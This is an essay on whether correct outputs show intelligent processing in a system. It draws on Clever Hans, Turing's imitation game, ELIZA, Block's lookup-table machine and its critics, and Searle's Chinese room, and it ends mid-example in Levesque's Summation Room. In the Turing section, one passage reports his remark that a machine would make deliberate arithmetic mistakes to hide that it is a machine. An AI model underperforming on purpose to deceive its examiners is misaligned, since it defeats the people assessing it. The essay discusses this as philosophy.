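# Whether correct outputs of an AI system demonstrate intelligent processing

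## What the question asks

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his right forefoot. He also seemed able to read, spell, recognise musical notes and name the day of the week for a given date. In September 1904, a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none. Hans has since become the standard example of how people can see that an answer is right without seeing how it was produced. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Programs answer exam questions, win games and prove theorems, and people disagree about whether these correct results demonstrate intelligent processing.

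In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst reported the comparison that settled the question about the horse. He tested each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Then they repeated the sum when both men knew the total.

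| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral from a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was getting his answers from the person who asked. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Hans began to tap when he saw questioners lean forward slightly to watch his foot. When he reached the right number, their heads involuntarily jerked very slightly upward, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

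Spectators had also seen signs of thought in how Hans tapped. He sometimes began one tap too many and drew his foot back, as if he had caught a mistake, and he tapped faster when the number was large. Pfungst could produce both effects. Hans drew his foot back when the questioner jerked his head slightly late, and he tapped faster when the questioner leaned farther forward. Von Osten leaned farther when he expected a long count.

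The experiments showed that Hans could not add and was instead starting and stopping his tapping on a visual cue. He did this well, reacting in about 0.3 seconds, by Pfungst's estimate, to movements that uninformed onlookers never noticed. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer rules out only cues from the questioner. A horse that had memorized a list of sums would also have passed, so Pfungst claimed too much when he reasoned beforehand that a right answer without a knowing questioner "could be the result of a rational process only".

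### Three separate questions

We can ask three questions about Hans, or about any system that gives answers: are the answers right, how does the system produce them, and is that way of producing them intelligent? The first is about *output*, whatever the system returns for a given input, such as an answer, a proof or a move in a game. The second is about *process*, the steps inside the system that lead from input to output. The third is about *intelligent processing*, whatever kind of internal process makes behaviour count as intelligent. Philosophers still dispute which kind that is.

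Suppose three sealed boxes each print 408 when someone types in 17 × 24. The first contains a *lookup table*, a stored list that pairs each input with its answer, so it does no arithmetic when the question is entered. The second runs an *algorithm*, a fixed step-by-step procedure, which here multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, then adds the two to get 408. The third sends the question to a clerk in the next room and prints the clerk's reply. All three answers are correct, and nobody can tell from the 408 alone which box printed it.

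Examining how a system produces its outputs can reveal its process without settling whether that process is intelligent. A pocket calculator multiplies by an algorithm, and few people call it intelligent. Yet most people would say that a child who does the same multiplication on paper is thinking. Either the child is doing something more than the written steps, or the steps themselves involve more intelligence than people like to credit to a calculator, and no number of correct answers can show which is true.

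Many programs use *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often shorten the work, instead of a complete list of answers or a procedure that is sure to succeed. A chess player uses a heuristic when looking first at the moves that give check. A rule can also be good enough for a test without being the rule the examiner had in mind. For example, a program asked to multiply 17 by 24 on a multiple-choice test can multiply just the last digits, 7 and 4, and pick the answer that ends in 8 if there is only one. Neural networks also learn shortcuts of this sort in training.

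### Three senses of "demonstrate"

The claim that correct outputs demonstrate intelligent processing may mean that only an intelligent process could produce them. A single counterexample defeats this claim, even a machine that nobody could build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the standard objection to reading Turing's test this way is that "brute force" methods could yield the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block makes an argument of this kind by imagining a machine that answers everything from a stored list.

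A weaker claim is that correct outputs make an intelligent process more probable. How much more depends on a ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of these outputs if the process is intelligent ÷ probability of these outputs if it is not)

Hans got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answers. A horse who could add would get about that many right, and so would a horse who watched the questioner's head. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and a thousand more sums under the same conditions would have left it there. Hans was also given 31 sums when no questioner knew the answers. This series was more informative because the two accounts predicted different results: a horse who could add should have got nearly all of the sums right, and a cue-reader almost none. Hans got three right.

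People may also mean that an intelligent process is the *best explanation* of the outputs. Whether it is depends on the available alternatives. Before Pfungst's experiments, these included von Osten's slouch hat, the carrots in his pocket, thought-waves, and the N-rays that some physicists had briefly believed in. Given those alternatives, it was not foolish to think that the horse could count. Pfungst's explanation was better because it also accounted for the failures. Hans gave answers that were one too high or one too low, became less accurate towards evening, and got nothing right when the questioner stood more than four and a half metres away.

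People arguing about AI often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "demonstrate". *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, describes two attitudes that he considers contradictory and well founded. Philosophers generally hold that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence. Yet if a machine really did pass a full test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem mere orneriness. Much of the conflict disappears if the philosophers are denying that passing guarantees intelligence, while the other attitude is a judgement about evidence. An imaginary machine that passes without intelligence is enough to refute the guarantee, but it hardly affects a claim about probability unless there is some reason to expect to meet such a machine.

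### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, because he thought the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. On the usual interpretation, the machine has to pass for a human, and the other player is a real human.

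Turing offered success in this game as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so a machine that fails might still think. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Diane Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, concludes that the game cannot be a definition of thinking, and cites a 1952 broadcast in which Turing said that he did not want to give one. Turing also did not set a pass mark. The figures that people often treat as one, a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, come from his prediction of what computers would manage in about fifty years.

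It is less clear how Turing thought success in the imitation game would support the claim that a machine thinks. Proudfoot distinguishes three readings. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so success guarantees it. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking brain. On the third reading, which Proudfoot has defended, whether a machine thinks depends partly on us, and it thinks if we respond to it in the game as we would to a thinker.

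Amir Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, takes Turing in the strong sense. He argues that Turing's criterion treats a system that reasons its way to an answer as equivalent to one that finds the same answer in a table, and that AI research has inherited this indifference to process. Turing's paper only partly supports his reading of Turing. Turing compared his game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He also considered a machine that merely plays back a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and thought that satisfactory and sustained answers about the sonnet would set a machine apart from such an "easy contrivance". Turing cared about the difference between understanding and repetition, and expected questioning to reveal it. But the interrogator sees only the typed text, so Konigsberg is right that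 the game cannot distinguish two processes that would produce the same text under any questioning.

Wrong outputs are ambiguous too. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he remarked that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine, so an examiner who marked only the sum would learn very little about such a machine.

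### ELIZA

A program can do well in typed conversation by following very simple rules. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose main script imitates a psychotherapist. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". One of the patterns stored with that keyword looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", and splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A companion rule puts only the third part into a fixed frame, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program does not process the meaning of "hate" and would treat a nonsense word in its place the same way.

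A few additions make the replies seem attentive. Keywords have ranks, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" can override "I", and the program prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. If it finds no keyword, it may print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reuse something it saved earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program had stored an earlier sentence containing "my" and reused it because it found no keyword, though the reply looks like a therapist making a connection.

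Weizenbaum (1966) reported that some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. He attributed this largely to the psychiatric setting. When a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose, rather than that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users likewise assumed purpose and understanding that the program did not have. Weizenbaum thought that to understand people, a listener must be able to draw valid conclusions from what they tell it, as well as keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded almost everything a user typed.

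ELIZA shows that apt replies in a short, friendly exchange are weak evidence of intelligent processing, because a few dozen rules can produce them. This does not refute Turing, whose interrogator compares two players and tries to identify the machine. Weizenbaum called the reaction of ELIZA's users a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experimental design would make it rigorous.

Explaining how a process works also doesn't show that it is unintelligent. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains a program in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding it as intelligent. Turing had already noticed that people find a machine's method "rather base", whatever it is, once it is described to them. If being explicable were enough to disqualify a process, a complete account of the brain would disqualify people. The case against ELIZA is more specific: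 its rules treat a sentence the same way whatever the words in the gap mean, and they derive no conclusions from it.

### Benchmarks, language models and reasoning traces

Researchers who distrust impressions from conversation compare systems by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Many of the systems they now score are *language models*, neural networks trained to predict text and often trained further to solve problems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which the training adjusts. Nobody writes a script of rules for it, so nobody can learn how it produces its answers by reading one, as Weizenbaum could with ELIZA. Turing allowed for something like this in 1950, when he admitted to his game machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

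A benchmark score also means something different for a model than for a person. After OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored highly on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, Melanie Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that examiners make two assumptions about human candidates. They assume that a candidate has not memorised vast collections of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers one question correctly can answer a very similar one. With a model, someone has to check both assumptions. Konigsberg makes the related point that we know a good deal about how people grow up, learn and use their brains, which helps us infer what goes on inside them from what they say. We can't rely on that knowledge for a machine, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion about process unless there is other evidence.

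Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. The trace is itself part of the output, so it doesn't directly show how the model reached the answer. Its steps may be correct without being the steps that led to the answer.

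## An unintelligent machine that answers everything correctly

A machine could, in principle, hold in storage every answer it will ever give, along with any working it shows. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a machine to argue that no pattern of behaviour, however good and however varied, is enough to make something intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has four steps:

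1. On the view he attacks, anything that can respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that only searches a stored list of conversations could respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks.
3. That machine is not intelligent.
4. So the view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block called this last claim *psychologism*. It implies that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behavior while one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. The difference would lie in how each system processes what it hears to produce what it says.

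### The view Block attacks

Block wanted to refute the best version of the behavioural view, so he began by repairing it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. That makes the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether a machine had failed through bad luck. A better version defines intelligence as a *disposition* to pass, since something can have a disposition and still fail on a given day.

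This version still depends on the judges. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or pass an unintelligent one because they are gullible, as many of ELIZA's users were. Block therefore removed the judges by supposing that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence, though he doubted this was possible and called the assumption an enormous concession. Intelligence then becomes the disposition to give sensible replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be able to reply sensibly to everything an interrogator might have said, so it no longer matters how clever the actual questions are.

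A disposition can be written as a list of conditionals of the form "if the input is *i*, the output is *o*". Philosophers already had three standard objections to defining mental states this way. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire makes people do depends on their other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream won't reach for the cone if he thinks it is full of axle grease. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. And a paralysed person can be in pain without any disposition to wince.

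Block found that these objections, when applied to intelligence, show only that something can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently. A machine might believe, for instance, that acting intelligently was against its interests. The objections don't show that something could be disposed to act intelligently without being intelligent. An actor who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

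Block replaced dispositions with *capacities* to protect the view from the objections that do work. The conditionals for a capacity also mention the system's internal state, as in "if the system is in state *s* and the input is *i*, the output is *o*". A paralysed person would reply sensibly if their nerves and muscles worked, and someone feigning stupidity would do so if they no longer had a motive to feign, so both have the capacity without the disposition. The repaired view, which Block called the neo-Turing Test conception, is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. A strict behaviourist may object that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block welcomed this objection because he meant to show that even this concession would not save the view.

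### How the machine works

If the test lasts an hour, a typist can enter only a limited number of characters, so the number of possible strings of sentences is enormous but finite. From these, Block selected the ones that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the interrogator asks for it. A huge, well-funded team could in principle list all these conversations. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

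The machine that uses the list is simple. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a short example in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). The judge remarks that it is sunny, and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. The judge admits lying about the sun, and the machine types, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The machine produced this reply by matching the remarks so far against its list and printing the next line, though it looks like a joke by someone who has followed the conversation.

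Block also described the list as a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark. Under each reply, they put every remark the interrogator might make next, with one sensible reply to each, and so on. Conversations that begin the same way share a branch, which saves a great deal of space but does not make the machine more intelligent.

The programmers could prepare for a longer test by writing a longer list. They could in principle prepare a robot the same way, by listing every sequence of sensations it could have and storing a suitable movement for each. The list would be finite if the robot's senses worked like those of Block's imagined Martians, whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only a finite number of such series can occur in a given time, and nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because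 of their eyes.

The machine has the capacity that the neo-Turing Test conception requires. Yet according to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. Unlike the machine, the radio has no capacity to reply by itself, because the other person has to hear the question first. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never see what the interrogator types.

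Block admitted a gap in this argument. Psychologism is about two systems that behave exactly alike, but he had described only a machine that replies sensibly, which need not reply exactly as any real person would. He filled the gap by supposing that the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. During the test, Bertha and the machine would then give the same replies to the same remarks, but only Bertha would be thinking.

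The idea of such a machine predates Block's paper. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a version in 1956, which Jack Copeland quotes in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper. Their machine has a complete set of "arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" and looks up the right one in a kind of dictionary, based on everything that has happened so far. They thought it would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking, but not the ordinary meaning of the word. According to McDermott, they concluded that a definition of thinking must include something about how the machine arrives at its responses. Block reached much the same conclusion, but he first made the best case for the behavioural view and then answered objections at length.

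### Martians and grandmasters

Under psychologism, a being can be intelligent even if it doesn't think as humans do. Block showed this with a thought experiment in which humans meet Martians, learn their language, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that human and Martian minds work very differently, as if two teams of engineers had made different design decisions. One team might store information as English sentences and write rules of inference for English. The other might first translate everything into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure, which takes extra work but makes the rules simpler. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such differences that the Martians were unintelligent.

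Psychologism therefore excludes at least one kind of processing without limiting intelligence to a single kind. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He wished he could say more about what this richness was, but did not think he needed to. Anyone could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive, even without a better definition to offer.

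Critics might still accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligence." People ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone can do, and Block seems to add a condition about what goes on inside. He answered with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws. He got the method from a comic book, but anyone watching would think him brilliant until they learned how he did it.

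People can stop calling a performance intelligent without redefining intelligence, because they already accept that a performance can mislead when it echoes someone else's intelligence, as Clever Hans's tapping echoed his questioner's. The story of Jones is therefore a good answer to the charge of redefinition, but it doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent. Jones relays moves while the grandmasters are thinking, so he is more like the two-way radio than the machine. He also has thoughts of his own, just not about the chess.

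Block saw that echoing could not fully explain why the machine was unintelligent. In a note, he imagined an identical machine created by cosmic accident. Its replies would echo nobody, but he thought it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. His verdict therefore rests on how the machine replies, by matching a string and printing the next line, and not on who wrote the lines.

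### Programmers, size and time

Block argued that the cleverness of his machine belongs to its programmers, but that this isn't true of every machine. If his machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a response to that very conversation, and deserves the credit for it. A machine that could learn and solve problems by general methods would come up with things its engineers had never considered. The engineers would have made it intelligent, but the intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents who brought it up. McDermott agrees, and gives the example of a game-playing program that finds a forced win its programmer could never have seen.

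Some critics ask what Block would say if he turned out to work like his machine. He compared this to asking atheists what they would say if they turned out to be God. They would then have to grant that God exists, but this gives them no reason to abandon atheism now. Block conceded that if the word "intelligence" applies to whatever humans do, his view depends on the empirical claim that humans do not search lists of stored conversations. He thought common sense and cognitive psychology overwhelmingly supported that claim.

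The machine is also far too big to build. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs fewer entries, because it has to branch only at the interrogator's remarks. If those make up half of the hundred sentences, the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still hopeless.

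Block's main reply was that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he attacked is about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, even in a universe with different physics. He added that the tapes might fit inside a human head in a region where matter was infinitely divisible. The laws of human psychology could be the same there as here, so treating the neo-Turing Test conception as a law of psychology would not save it either.

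Copeland accepts that the machine is possible in this sense but denies that it refutes Turing. Its possibility shows only that "whatever plays the imitation game well thinks" is false in some possible world where a computer can store and search an astronomically large table. If Turing had been defining thinking, the principle would have to hold in every possible world, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. But Turing offered no definition and needed the principle to be true only in the actual world. Copeland also quotes a 1952 discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman described a chess program that would take thousands of millions of years to find the best move. Turing answered that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this "time factor".

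This is a good defence of Turing, but Block's argument still applies to anyone who does define intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies. Shieber and the computer scientist Hector Levesque have also answered Block with arguments about the machine's physical size.

Block's suggestion that something like his machine might be feasible is less convincing. The test might use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Real people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine need not do better. A "relatively small number of trees" together with a set of tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. He gave no evidence for this, but his argument does not depend on the machine being feasible.

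McDermott objects strongly to the suggestion and sees no reason to think that a short list of tricks could shrink the table enough while leaving the program as simple-minded as before. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and warns the machine to remember it. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give. A programmer could replace these with a single set of branches and a slot that stores the name, but the program would then be keeping track of something the judge said. McDermott writes that "one man's tricks are another man's trade," because a programmer who goes on adding devices like this will soon be doing ordinary AI research.

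One could also object that the machine passes only because its programmers know how long the test will last. Block answered that people can't go on forever either, and that few could manage a test lasting ninety years. A behaviourist might reply that human language could continue indefinitely if death, boredom and limited memory didn't interfere, whereas a list must run out. Block agreed that this was probably true. But to say so, the behaviourist has to distinguish the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, and imagine improving some while leaving others alone. This requires a theory of the mind's internal workings, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to use.

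### The objection from exponential search

AI researchers had a separate reason to deny that the machine is intelligent. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search". If each extra step in a problem multiplies the work by ten, three extra steps multiply it by a thousand, and an exhaustive method soon becomes useless. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. The machine would no longer count as intelligent, because its memory must grow exponentially with the length of the test.

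Block replied that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism. If two systems give the same replies to every remark, one by an explosive method and the other by an economical one, only the economical system is intelligent on the amended definition, although no one could tell them apart by talking to them. The amendment is therefore a condition on the process, though a very weak one. Block's reply seems right, regardless of how well the amendment works as a definition.

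Block also thought that the requirement about exponential growth worked badly. It might mean that a system must avoid such growth altogether, or only that it must delay it for long enough. Human minds may only delay it, so people could count as unintelligent under the strict reading. Under the lenient reading, a version of Block's own machine might pass a reasonably short test and so count as intelligent.

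Block then looked for an unintelligent system that avoids the explosion completely. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's typing by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. To continue for another year, it would only have to keep solving the same equations. Block thought this computer would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy, even while its typing matched a philosopher's. But he called it only "arguably" unintelligent and admitted that he had no space to argue the point. Many people who would deny that a list can think would accept that a complete simulation of a brain can, so this example is much weaker than his original one.

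### Ben-Yami on the machine's behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but denies that its internal processing is the reason. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he said we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers it was given in advance. If the programmers had stored stupid answers, it would answer stupidly. Ben-Yami regards this as a fact about the machine's linguistic behaviour, so he thinks the example supports behaviourism. The machine fools the interrogator only because the interrogator doesn't know this fact.

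The behaviour that Ben-Yami means is hard to find. During the hour, Aunt Bertha and the machine that the programmers modelled on her give the same reply to every possible sequence of remarks, so nothing that either would say shows that one of them is limited to stored answers. Changing the machine's tape would change what it says, but enough changes to Bertha's brain would also change what she says. These are facts about what happens when the insides change. Stressing that the answers came from somebody else doesn't help either, because nobody would have supplied the answers to Block's accidental machine, and that would not make it any more intelligent.

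Ben-Yami's proposed alternative to behaviourism gives him a better defence. He holds that what someone thinks or wants depends on things that are or could become public, including but not limited to behaviour. The machine's tape and search program might count as public in this sense, since anyone who opened the machine could inspect them. But then Ben-Yami, like Block, would be allowing an inspection of the machine to overturn a judgement based on its conversation. His denial fails if "linguistic behaviour" means what a system says and would say. If the phrase also covers where the answers came from, he can keep his denial, but the interrogator will need more than a transcript.

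### McDermott on what the table would be

McDermott denies that the machine is obviously unintelligent. He says almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion, and he suspects many of them are picturing something like a large chatbot. A real table would have to include the timing of each keystroke, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. It would also have to cover everything the judge might type. McDermott limited each remark to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and estimated that there would be about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn, which is more branches than the observable universe has room for. With fifty turns, that comes to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations, although he printed the total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

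He then asks where the replies would come from. If an actor sat at the other end of the line and answered as Aunt Bertha, everyone would agree that no machine was passing the test. Now suppose a vast crowd of actors each prepared a reply to one possible next remark, and the computer played back whichever reply fit. The crowd could work two remarks ahead of the judge, or three, or a whole hour. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine. He therefore disqualifies any table that thinking beings wrote by acting out the conversations, which is how Block imagined people would write it.

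Block would say that there is such a point. Actors who work three remarks ahead still need to know what the judge said earlier, while actors who finish the whole table beforehand need to know nothing about the judge. But even if McDermott is right, his rule does not help defend the view that Block attacked, which is that the capacity to reply sensibly to everything is enough for intelligence. The rule excludes a machine because of where its answers came from, and someone who holds this view can't exclude a machine that has the capacity.

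In his main argument, McDermott gives the table a different origin. He supposes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, with beliefs, memories and the ability to reason. He says that anyone who thinks this is impossible doesn't need Block's argument, because they already believe that no program could be intelligent. The Bertha program runs in a loop, in which it reads a remark, uses its beliefs to work out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next remark.

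Programmers often use an *optimising compiler*, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, sometimes by working out results in advance. If storage cost nothing, a compiler could rewrite the Bertha program as follows:

1. It makes a separate branch for each remark that the judge might type first.
2. Since the remark in each branch is now fixed, it works out Bertha's reply and her new beliefs in advance, and stores the reply.
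3. It does the same for every possible second remark, third remark and so on, until the hour is used up.
4. It deletes the beliefs, because the stored replies already contain every effect that they could have had.

This leaves a huge list of instructions of the form "if the conversation so far is this, print that", which amounts to Block's table. The program behaved the same way at every stage. McDermott asks when it stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer. He thinks people go wrong by identifying with the part of the machine that looks up answers, as if it were a person who finds square roots in a printed table without understanding them. In his view, they should compare a person with the whole system, including the table.

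A compiler guarantees that the rewritten program will *behave* like the original. McDermott can't assume that it will also be as intelligent, because Block disputes exactly that. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't establish it either. Ben-Yami, discussing a different puzzle in his interview with Marshall, observes that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, but removing a great many does. Similarly, thousands of rewriting steps could remove a program's intelligence even if no single step does.

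The second step of the rewriting has a further problem. To find Bertha's reply to each remark, the compiler has to carry out the Bertha program's reasoning. If that program thinks, the thinking takes place while the compiler is building the table, and the finished machine only retrieves the results. A compiler that replaces 17 × 24 with 408 likewise does the multiplication itself, so the program it produces doesn't have to. McDermott says a table written by actors merely passes on the actors' thoughts. By the same reasoning, a table compiled from the Bertha program merely passes on that program's thoughts, so his first argument undermines his second.

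McDermott is right about another point. Any digital computer that runs for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so someone could in principle draw a tree of everything it might say in that time. The tree would look like Block's whether the computer reasoned its way to each reply or looked it up, so the existence of such a tree is not evidence for or against intelligence. Block's verdict applies only to a machine that stores the tree and searches it, and finding out whether a system does that requires examining how it works.

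## What limits on memory and random testing can establish

The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber both argue that behaviour can reveal something about the process behind it, because a machine can't store more than its memory can hold. Block's machine needs an impossibly long list of conversations, so a real machine that talks sensibly for long enough must be doing something other than searching such a list. Levesque starts from a different thought experiment, the Chinese room.

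### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when he receives certain others. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules because they identify every symbol by its shape. The people outside call one batch "a story" and another "questions", and they treat what he hands back as answers. Even if his answers became as good as a native speaker's, he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

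Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle disputed this, arguing that in the Chinese room he has everything the computer has but understands nothing.

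The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument in three steps. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then anything that runs a program for Chinese comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run such a program without coming to understand Chinese. So running the right program is not enough for understanding.

This conclusion goes much further than Block's. Block objected to one kind of processing, the search of a stored list, but Searle's rules could be any program. Block did not accept Searle's argument, and was one of the first to argue for what became known as the *systems reply*. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

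Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy disputed this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Dr. Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. McCarthy pointed out in a later *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that computers do something similar whenever they run an *interpreter*, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter that runs a chess program contains no rules of chess, yet the computer is playing chess.

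McCarthy is right that Searle's inference has a gap, because a process can have abilities that the person or program carrying it out lacks. But Searle fairly replied that the only reason to believe in a second, Chinese-speaking subject inside the man was that the man's answers were good, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute. Neither McCarthy nor Searle described what the rules would contain.

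### The Summation Room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) argued that Searle's Chinese Room argument depends on what kind of rule book it uses. Memorising some books teaches the reader a skill, as a thorough manual for translating between English and Chinese would for someone who already knew English. Other books would only let the reader fake the skill. Searle's argument needs a book that only allows faking, and Levesque claimed that no such book exists for Chinese.

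He couldn't show this directly, because nobody knows what a complete rule book for Chinese would look like. So he replaced Chinese with addition. A person who can't add sits in his Summation Room. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty 10-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the total.

Levesque's Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number on the sheet picks the chapter, the second picks the section, and the twentieth leads to a single entry, which is the correct total. Book A seems to show that Searle was right, because someone who uses it looks up totals rather than adding, even if they have somehow memorised the whole book.

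But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even with Levesque's generous estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial book doesn't help. He estimated that anyone could store at most about 10²⁰ entries, so the chance that a random sheet would be among them is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits, and rules for going through the columns from right to left with a three-digit running total. For 47 + 85 + 36, the method goes like this:

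1. The running total starts at 000, and the right-hand column holds 7, 5 and 6. The 7 makes the total 007.
2. The table entry for 5 and 7 is 12. The 2 becomes the last digit of the total and the 1 goes to the middle digit, which makes 012.
3. The entry for 6 and 2 is 08, which makes 018.
4. The user writes down the 8 and carries the 1, so the next column starts from 001.
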